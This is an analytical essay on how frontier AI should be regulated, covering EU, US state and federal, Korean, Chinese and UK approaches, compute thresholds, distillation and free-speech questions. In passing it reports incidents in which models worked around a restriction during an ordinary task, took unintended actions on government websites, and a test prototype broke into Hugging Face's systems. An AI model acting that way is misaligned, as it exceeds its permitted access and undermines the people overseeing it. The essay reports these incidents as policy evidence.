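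A single European body enforces the rules for models, which gives them an administrative advantage over the rules for uses. Enforcement against high-risk systems will depend largely on national authorities. According to Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which national contact point would be responsible.

### State laws in the US

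California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has rules on internal use and also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the lowest that counts as "large". The EU's maximum for the same company would be about 3%. The Californian law probably works more through publicity than fines. Once a company has published its framework for managing catastrophic risk, journalists, employees and customers can compare it with what the company does.

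New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended act is much closer to California's law, with the same thresholds for training compute and revenue, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

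New York's act still differs from California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The act also creates an AI oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own frontier-model law, SB 315.

### Where the federal bills stand

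In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal government would require audits of leading developers twice a year, and in exchange states would be unable to enforce their own laws on AI development for three years.

Few people outside the two offices liked the 269-page draft. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's regular audits would go beyond California's law, which relies on developers' own assessments. But supporters of the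 state laws would have to give up existing rules in exchange for a federal system that hasn't been set up yet.

In September Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different bill. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. At that rate, the penalty for a single violation lasting five days would exceed California's maximum of $1 million. Congress was far from agreeing on any bill that month, and President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

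Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Any bill that hasn't become law by early January 2027 expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Trump could still veto it, and an override would need two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance for light rules that both sides could accept. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, but the point about the veto is correct regardless. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

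The federal government has meanwhile begun to use a much older consumer protection law, which lets the Federal Trade Commission act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. If a company tells customers it has a safeguard that it doesn't have, the agency can act without a special law on AI. This power applies whatever a model's size or intended purpose, but it doesn't oblige companies to test their models for dangerous abilities.

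### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines both kinds of trigger. It imposes duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, and safety duties on very large systems. A decree sets the threshold for the latter at 10²⁶ FLOP. The example model would fall below that threshold, but a Korean hiring tool built on it could still be high-impact.

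China has regulated AI one technology at a time, starting with recommendation algorithms and then deepfakes. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in China, whatever their use. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures have no compute threshold, so they can cover a small public chatbot, but they don't cover a much larger model that a company uses only internally.

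## Should the law target uses, models or developers?

Most of the new laws on advanced models apply to a model based on how much computation was used to train it. Some critics of this approach want lawmakers to regulate only what people do with models, while others want the law to apply to the few companies that spend the most on AI.

### Does safety depend on the model or its context?

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for regulating how AI is used. In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

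Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. Suppose the criminal asks a model for an email that warns an employee about an urgent deadline and tells her to open the attached file. The email is ordinary. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model is never given. To stop the model from writing such emails, a developer would also have to stop it from writing many honest ones.

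Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 comes from a criminal, and a filter blocks 90% of the criminal requests and 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 criminal ones and about 10,000 honest ones. A real filter would probably do worse, because the two kinds of request look the same. Attacks are easier to catch with email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, because these tools can check the attachment or the link. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model.

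Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, make a similar point with cars. A pickup truck is more powerful than a Fiat, but a careful driver in the truck at 10 mph is much less dangerous than an inexperienced teenager in the Fiat at 90 mph. Likewise, a small model in a hospital may do more harm than a huge one in a research laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some limits to their argument. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also accept that some material, such as child sexual abuse images, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so developers should train models to refuse to make it. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket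 statements either way are unhelpful.

The phishing example is also a little dated. Writing an email is one small step in an attack, whereas the best models of 2026 can carry out a whole break-in. A model that does this has far more context than one that only writes the email, although that context may still not include whether the network's owner has agreed to a test.

Even if safety depends mostly on context, it doesn't follow that the law should regulate only uses. Narayanan and Kapoor want independent teams to test models for early warning of new kinds of attack. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Monitoring is easier than refusing bad requests one at a time because an analyst can look at everything an account has done. Both proposals place duties on suppliers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think safety is often a property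 of the surrounding systems and processes, but they conclude that the law should focus on the company that controls those systems.

A newer argument for regulating uses came in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on government websites. Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that developers can't guarantee how a model will behave, so lawmakers should decide how much unpredictability is acceptable in each use. They built a system that values shares. When they run it repeatedly on the same company, about two-thirds of the valuations fall within roughly 7% of the average. If the variation follows a normal distribution, about one in 20 would differ from the average by more than 14%. A regulator might accept that much variation in house designs but not in financial advice.

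This is a sensible way to set standards for a product with a clear purpose, but it would have done much less about the incidents that prompted the article. In some of them, a model given an ordinary task worked around a restriction, and limiting how much its answers may vary would not have prevented that.

### Can a law control something so easy to copy?

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but doubts that they can control the development of more capable models. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count the material, but anyone can copy a model in seconds, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather.

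Koonin adds that governments have strong reasons to cheat on any international agreement, because AI brings military as well as economic power. Restraint would also be unpopular at home, where patients, doctors and farmers would all have reasons to object, since giving up AI means giving up better medical diagnoses and faster drug development. A country that restrained its own developers might also fall behind others.

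These are good reasons not to expect a national law to prevent dangerous models worldwide, but much weaker reasons to leave developers unregulated. Koonin himself would require the leading US laboratories to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body see them in confidence. A government can also impose duties on any developer that sells in its market, as the EU does.

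Easy copying weakens use-based rules too, since a criminal who downloads a model and attacks from abroad is hard to punish under any law.

### Hammers, web protocols and cars

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is one of the clearest statements of the use-only position. Perault argues that governments have usually regulated how people use a technology, not how engineers build it. For example, US lawmakers did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email. Hitting someone with a hammer is a crime, but no special laws govern hammer making. Fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI, so Perault would rather train prosecutors to handle AI cases than write new rules for developers.

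Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies and would probably profit from lighter rules on developers. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but its historical examples are selective. Governments regulate both drivers and the design of cars, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* with the example of seatbelts. They also check medicines and aircraft before anyone may sell them. Whether AI is more like a hammer or an aircraft depends on how much damage one failure can do, which differs between a spam filter and a model that can break into a well-protected network.

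Existing laws may also be a poor fit for AI. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US government keeps regulating technology companies with laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare this to "technical debt", the shortcuts in a program that make every later change harder. They want Congress to rework those laws and create a new expert agency.

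Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, takes a more moderate position than Perault. She thinks managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of the most advanced models, and that developers can't be expected to do it alone. Her argument is a good reason to have use-based rules, but not to rely only on them.

### The burden on small firms

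A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, while a startup can't. Perault warns that rules on development would therefore leave a few big companies in control of AI and give consumers less choice. His employer has an interest here too, but others without that interest make a similar argument. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), wrote that the creator of a general-purpose tool can't ensure that nobody misuses it. If creators were liable for misuse, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools. He would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as health care and criminal justice.

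Howard is right to object to a law that makes every developer liable for everything users do. But lawmakers can apply the duties only to large developers, as California did with its strictest rules.

Use-based rules can be a heavy burden too, because they apply to many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to things like jobs, loans and health care. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Using a language model to draft the job description might also have required one.

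Some problems are easier to solve by regulating the developer. Ritchie notes that if regulators want a model to resist attempts to get around its safeguards, they can ask the developer once or ask thousands of intermediaries who lack the expertise and access to fix the model. He wants rules for developers in addition to rules on use. A firm that sells a hiring tool would still have to test it for bias, because nobody else knows how the firm's customers will use it.

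### Free speech in the United States

Rules on models may also conflict with the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relies on Americans' established right to receive information whatever its source and publishers' established right to make editorial choices. Barthold argues that AI companies make such choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave.

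How far this limits lawmakers depends on whether courts treat a model's output and its parameters (*weights*) as speech. Under *strict scrutiny*, the hardest test, a law must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, it must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict no more speech than necessary. A law meant to prevent mass casualties would have a good chance of passing intermediate scrutiny.

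Lawyers disagree about which test applies. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights or can read them. Its authors all think SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have survived a free-speech challenge, though they disagree about whether it was good policy. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to the strongest protection. The question was still open in October 2026, when Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommended building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case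 courts decide that weights are speech.

Mark and Scher (2025), who want much stricter rules, also see a legal difficulty. In *Governing AI R&D*, they say that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights but probably does protect the algorithms behind them. They also classify limits on releasing open models as a *prior restraint*, a government block on publication in advance, which US courts rarely allow.

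The free-speech argument is therefore strongest against requiring a licence to publish a model. It is weaker against a duty to test a model or protect it from theft, although forcing a company to publish its test results could also raise free-speech problems. Regulating uses does not avoid the issue entirely, because a law about what a medical chatbot may tell patients also restricts a model's output.

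### Why is training compute a weakening proxy?

Lawmakers chose training compute because it is a guide to capability and developers can estimate it in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that SB 1047's supporters mostly wanted the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as a rough line between the next generation of models and GPT-4 and its competitors. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at exactly that amount of compute.

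The training-compute threshold soon looked less useful. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a *reasoning model* trained to work through a problem before answering. Much of its improvement came from a new kind of training and from the computing power it used while answering. The same model could do better on many tasks by using more computing power to answer, with no increase in training compute.

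OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that beat many of the leading models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Hackers need to code, so a law that didn't cover these models could have missed an increase in risk. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and the combined system may be more dangerous than a single large model above the threshold.

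*Distillation* weakens the proxy further. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Take the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters, which needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Suppose it writes 2 trillion tokens of text for a student with 20 billion parameters. Training the student takes:

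6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 1/150 of the teacher's training compute. The teacher also uses about two operations per parameter per token to generate the text, or 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The EU counts this computation too, which raises the student's total to about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still less than a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The student may not be as good as the teacher, but it may be good enough at one dangerous task. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but lawmakers removed that provision in March 2026, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

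Better training methods have a similar effect. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below both the Californian and European thresholds.

Even counting the operations is becoming harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a training run that crashed and restarted, or an experiment that didn't improve the model. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all its computation might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever method keeps them below the threshold.

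The threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in its dataset. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Regulators could spend their time reading paperwork about models that have become ordinary and miss a small, dangerous one.

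Counting models overstates this burden somewhat, since one company can train several of them and California's strictest duties also depend on revenue. The threshold can still be useful as a first filter, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends. Frazier and Reddie, who want regulation to focus on context, also think that high compute could trigger closer scrutiny of a model's training data and intended uses. Mistakes in filtering matter much less if the next step is only a test than if it is an expensive set of permanent duties, or no duties at all.

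### Is the EU's category really based on risk?

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Some critics object that the Act's rules for general-purpose models don't follow this definition. No one can calculate the probability of a particular harm from a model with no particular use, and the Act describes systemic risk in terms of broad effects on the EU market or society. On this view, the systemic-risk category regulates a technology and only appears to regulate risk. The Act also has no separate step for weighing a model's benefits against its dangers.

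The objection is a fair criticism of the compute threshold, which measures neither probability nor severity. It is less convincing about the category as a whole, because regulators can estimate parts of the risk. They can measure how often a model breaks into a test network, and estimate how many people could misuse it and how much harm an attack on a hospital would do. These estimates are rough, but so are estimates of the harm from a hiring tool that nobody has sold yet. For dangers that no one has measured, the duty to test helps establish whether there is a serious risk, so it would be circular to require proof of a serious risk before testing.

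### Can the law use measured capability instead?

If compute is a poor substitute for capability, lawmakers could use capability itself to decide which models the law covers. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks in question and to update the definition regularly. A small distilled model could then count as a frontier model, while a large but mediocre one would not. The EU's rules on systemic risk already rely partly on capability.

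In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan were sceptical of basing the law on a model's properties, because researchers disagreed about which properties were dangerous and how to measure them. Tests in 2026 have partly settled this for hacking. But Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued that if a dangerous result brings a developer under a strict law, the developer has a reason not to look for one, and better tests don't solve that problem.

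A negative test result can also mislead. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, and a law covers only models that succeed at least once in 12 test attempts. The chance that this model fails all 12, and so is not covered, is 0.9¹², or about 28%. A criminal who used it to make 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

Test results also depend on the software and tools testers give the model. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that testers can't predict what a system will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet, and recommends evaluating systems continuously in real use instead of certifying them once before release. This is a good reason to repeat tests, but early tests are still useful. If a model can already break into networks, it helps to know that before anyone gives it better tools.

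Measured capability probably works best as a second step. The law could require testing when a model passes a compute or spending threshold, or when an expert raises a warning, and could then apply stricter duties depending on the results. Independent testing would reduce developers' temptation to overlook dangerous capabilities. However, a compute threshold misses small models, and someone would still have to decide which of the many to test.

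### How would entity-based regulation work?

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law on the most advanced AI to apply to companies that spend a lot on developing it. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only research and development aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning comparable to a typical human's, counts. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine several tests.

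Some supporters of regulating developers compare AI companies with banks. A medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank manages its money badly, so regulators supervise the whole institution. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's products, because its safety depends on how the developer updates it, watches for attacks and controls access.

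The approach would cover risks that have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal the secret of a new training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a safety system. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a powerful agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. A rule based on the powerful agent alone could miss the danger of connecting the two.

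Ball and Ramakrishnan do not commit themselves to particular duties, but they describe a range:

- At the light end, developers would disclose new capabilities, safety tests and important internal uses of their models.
- Stricter laws could require a risk management plan, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions.
- At the heavy end, the government could supervise a laboratory as closely as a nuclear power station, with licences and continuous inspections.

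They think some transparency is clearly worthwhile but take no position on the rest.

Regular disclosure would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers often adjust an existing model or connect it to new software, so a law that required a report for each new model would have to define which changes count. Under an entity-based law, a company could instead report at fixed intervals on everything it was training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between. Regulators would still have to judge which decisions were major.

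Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much to the other approaches. Their proposal excludes narrow systems that process insurance claims or recognize faces, and they accept that some use-based rules may be necessary. They also consider a mixed law, under which a developer that trains one very large model must follow rules about its conduct as a whole. California's SB 53 is close to this.

### Where the entity-based approach is weak

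A developer could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting itself into subsidiaries. If five subsidiaries divided $3 billion of research equally, each would spend only $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot when only a few firms are at the frontier.

Measuring the spending could be harder than they suggest. A large technology company may use the same engineers and chips for a language model, an advertising system and a search engine. Regulators or the company would have to decide how much of the shared cost counts, and the definition's reference to human reasoning is open to interpretation. But accountants routinely divide shared costs, and a company far above the threshold would still be above it after moving a few salaries to other projects.

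Koonin also argues that AI laboratories could escape bank-style supervision more easily than banks can. A bank can't easily leave because it needs a licence, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI laboratory could move abroad, spread its work across countries or publish its models. A company that depends on American or European customers would find leaving expensive, but a developer that gives its model away may not need customers there.

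The approach also does little about capable models from smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using the most advanced models.

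Openly released models make this weakness more serious, because a law may cover a large developer but none of those who later modify its model. Ball has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which competes with the publishers of open models. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he argued in July that open models discourage investment in frontier development, a claim the article disputes. His new job is relevant to how readers weigh his recent views on open models. It doesn't count against the proposal, which he co-wrote before he took the job, especially since the proposal would place duties on OpenAI.

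### The same four cases under each approach

The three approaches cover different harms, as four cases show:

| Case | Use-based rules | Model-based rules | Entity-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Cover the seller and the employer | May cover the supplier of the underlying model | Cover the supplier only if it is large, and may ignore bias |
| Criminal's cyberattack | Punish the attacker, if caught | Can require tests and safeguards before release | Can also require a large developer to monitor accounts and prevent theft |
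| Accident in internal testing | Mostly miss it | Depends on which models and stages count | Can cover the developer's conduct from the start |
| Capable model from a small firm | Cover harmful uses, usually afterwards | Compute triggers may miss it; capability triggers could cover it | Miss it |

Use-based rules are clearly the best of the three for the biased hiring tool, because they apply to the seller and the employer regardless of the underlying model's size. A developer could spend $10 billion a year on research, follow every rule on catastrophic risk, and still supply a model that marks down applicants with career breaks.

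The law should address the cyberattack through duties on the supplier as well as criminal law. Model-based and entity-based laws can both require the developer to test for hacking ability and limit access to it. An entity-based law is better suited to requiring account monitoring and security against theft, because these are continuing activities of the company, not properties of a model. Neither kind of law helps much once the criminal has a copy of the model on a private machine.

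Entity-based rules have their clearest advantage in accidents during testing. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's duties covered the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face's systems. An entity-based law would cover OpenAI because of its spending, whichever model had caused the accident. Lawmakers would still have to write a duty to contain tests and report break-ins. Bastians and Herbosch describe how much the EU's reporting duty depends on a single definition, and a badly drafted entity-based law could have the same problem. A law based on developers' spending would also miss an accident at a small independent testing organisation.

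Suppose a firm with 40 employees spends $30 million on the distilled student model described above and publishes its weights. The model is unusually good at hacking. At 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it is far below the American thresholds and the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and the firm's spending is only 3% of Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. The EU could still designate the model because of its capabilities, but only if someone noticed them. A general duty to test before publication would cover the firm, but it would also cover thousands of harmless models and again burden small developers. A lighter rule could require tests only when a developer distils a model already known to be dangerous, but it would work only if the firm disclosed where its training data came from.

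## What do rules aimed at catastrophic risk leave out, and can the two approaches be joined?

Laws on the most advanced models cover sudden and very large harms, and the EU's Code of Practice prioritizes four dangers, so discrimination gets much less attention. Researchers and lawyers have proposed ways to connect these rules with those on bias and privacy, though there are also good arguments for keeping them separate.

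### Harms that do not count as catastrophes

California's SB 53 treats harm as catastrophic only if a single incident of a listed kind causes mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose many lenders use the same model and it wrongly charges two million borrowers an extra $1,000 each. The loss would total $2 billion, twice the law's threshold, but it wouldn't qualify because it builds up through two million separate decisions and because unfair lending isn't a listed danger.

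Lawmakers left such harms out on purpose. Maldonado points out that other laws, which regulate how people use AI, are meant to protect privacy and civil rights. California and Illinois have laws of both kinds. The borrowers would do better to rely on lending and discrimination law, which doesn't require anyone to prove a catastrophe. But those laws mostly apply to the lender, and the fault may be in a model that the lender can't inspect.

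### How the Code of Practice chose its risks

The EU could not leave discrimination out so easily, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The independent experts who drafted the Code had to decide what that required of a company testing a model.

Their first draft, in late 2024, listed six systemic risks. The Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the list favoured theoretical dangers over documented harms to people's rights (CDT, 2024). The second draft separated the main risks from additional ones. In the third, the drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one (Tech Policy Press, *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*).

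The final version restored some of what the third draft had taken away. The two texts are the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from July:

| | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that companies must always assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four |
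| Discrimination, privacy, child abuse images | Listed "for potential consideration" | Companies must draw on them when listing possible risks |
| When another risk needs full assessment | If it is foreseeable and specific to the most advanced capabilities | If it is specific to those capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale |
| Measurable levels of danger | Compulsory for the four, optional for others | Compulsory for the four; other criteria allowed where levels don't suit the risk |

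The final Code is better at catching new dangers than widespread ones. If a model marked down job applicants with career breaks, its developer would list discrimination as a possible risk, then ask whether the problem is specific to the most advanced capabilities. If older and weaker models made the same mistake, the developer could answer no and stop there. It could do so even if half of Europe's large employers used the model, because the Code requires the link to advanced capabilities but treats wide reach only as a contributing factor.

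### What civil society groups objected to

In March 2025, 16 organisations and individuals objected in a joint letter that CDT published, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the third draft let companies choose which risks to rights they would investigate. Outside assessors wouldn't correct a bad choice, because they would examine only the risks that the company had identified. The signatories included rights groups such as ARTICLE 19, but also The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work on the dangers of advanced AI.

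One of the drafters' three main reasons for their choice was that many companies already had safety frameworks, so a Code that resembled them would be easier to follow. The CDT letter replied that all but one of those frameworks did not seriously address human rights or child abuse images, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. This is a good reply, because a Code modelled on existing frameworks will also have their gaps.

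The drafters also argued that other laws would handle these risks better. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) went through those laws one by one:

- The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to every product built on an advanced model. Where they do apply, the product's maker has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which may exclude a flaw in the model underneath.
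- EU data protection law covers some models, but regulators have to decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines.
- The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to rights.

CDT somewhat overstates the first gap, because the maker of a hiring tool can test it for bias and switch to another model. But the drafters' argument is weaker now that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for hiring tools.

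The third reason was legal. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the drafters concluded that ordinary discrimination didn't qualify. CDT answered that the Act's recitals mention discrimination and describe risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also cited research finding that larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers.

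The drafters have the better argument about the wording, because recitals help to interpret a law but can't override its definitions. The research on dialect is still a problem for them, since it suggests that some discrimination gets worse as models improve. A company that took this seriously would test each new model for such bias instead of assuming that only older models have it.

Others thought the list of four risks was already too demanding. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* warned that the selected risks would exclude smaller developers and researchers.

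Reactions to the final Code were mixed. Brando Benifei said he and his colleagues in the European Parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But he and other members also complained that late changes had weakened the rules on risk assessment and public transparency. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS called the final text more balanced than the drafts but still thought it put companies' interests first.

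The drafters wanted a narrow scope. In a statement published with the final chapter, they said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They asked the European Commission to consider clarifying that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That would keep inspectors focused on the most dangerous models, but it would also make it easier for a company to disregard the risk of discrimination.

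### From "Safety" to "Security" in the UK

The British government made a similar choice more openly. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

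Kyle said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disagreed. He said in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had earlier committed its institute to tackling a wider range of harms, and that it was unclear who would now do so. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) noted the new partnership with military scientists and warned that advanced AI carries serious risks when governments use it for national security.

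Kyle (2025) answered the question about responsibility ten days after the announcement, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that systems are trustworthy) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. He also wrote that governments couldn't ignore the possible danger from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them. The institute, which no longer had "Safety" in its name, had therefore dropped bias, a central concern of AI ethics, but kept loss of control.

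The government launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge with up to £400,000, while the institute grew out of a task force with initial funding of £100 million. Testing advanced models is expensive, and nobody has shown that the money would otherwise have gone to research on bias. Still, this is the kind of shift that critics mean by distraction. The institute's specialisation has also had benefits, including some of the best public evidence on AI hacking.

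The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". That wording would allow it to study bias again.

### Which risks do researchers study?

Companies are best placed to see how their products affect people, but they publish little about it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for terms related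 to high-stakes uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and copyright.

Only 4% of the company papers dealt with these areas. Companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and by the end of the period only academics were paying attention to ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap largely to commercial incentives, because a company that studies the harm its product causes may produce evidence for a lawsuit against itself.

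However, the universities did hardly better, at 6%, and they have no such products to protect, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause, which the paper also discusses, is that outsiders can't see how people use these systems. For example, Anthropic has a tool for studying conversations while preserving privacy, but when the paper came out it covered only users of the company's own app. It did not cover products that other businesses had built on Claude, which would include a hiring tool.

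The percentages probably understate the work on deployed systems somewhat. A paper can study medical advice without using any of the chosen words in its abstract, and companies test products without publishing the results. The sample also leaves out many ethics researchers because they work at other universities or nonprofits. Better access to data would help settle how large the gap is. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers structured access to records of how deployed systems behave, with some legal protection for companies that provide it.

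The *AI Risk Repository*, which Peter Slattery and colleagues published at MIT in 2024, gives a broader view of AI risks. It sorts 777 risks from 43 existing lists into 7 domains and 23 narrower groups. The average list covered only 34% of the groups, and the most complete covered 70%. More than 70% of the lists mentioned privacy or security, while 44% mentioned misinformation.

Slattery and colleagues also recorded when each harm would occur. About 65% of the risks arose after deployment and 10% before it, with the timing of the rest unclear or unspecified. Companies thus concentrate their research on the stage before release, while most of the listed risks arise later. But these figures count the risks people wrote down, so they don't measure how likely or severe the harms are. Research done before release can also prevent harm after it.

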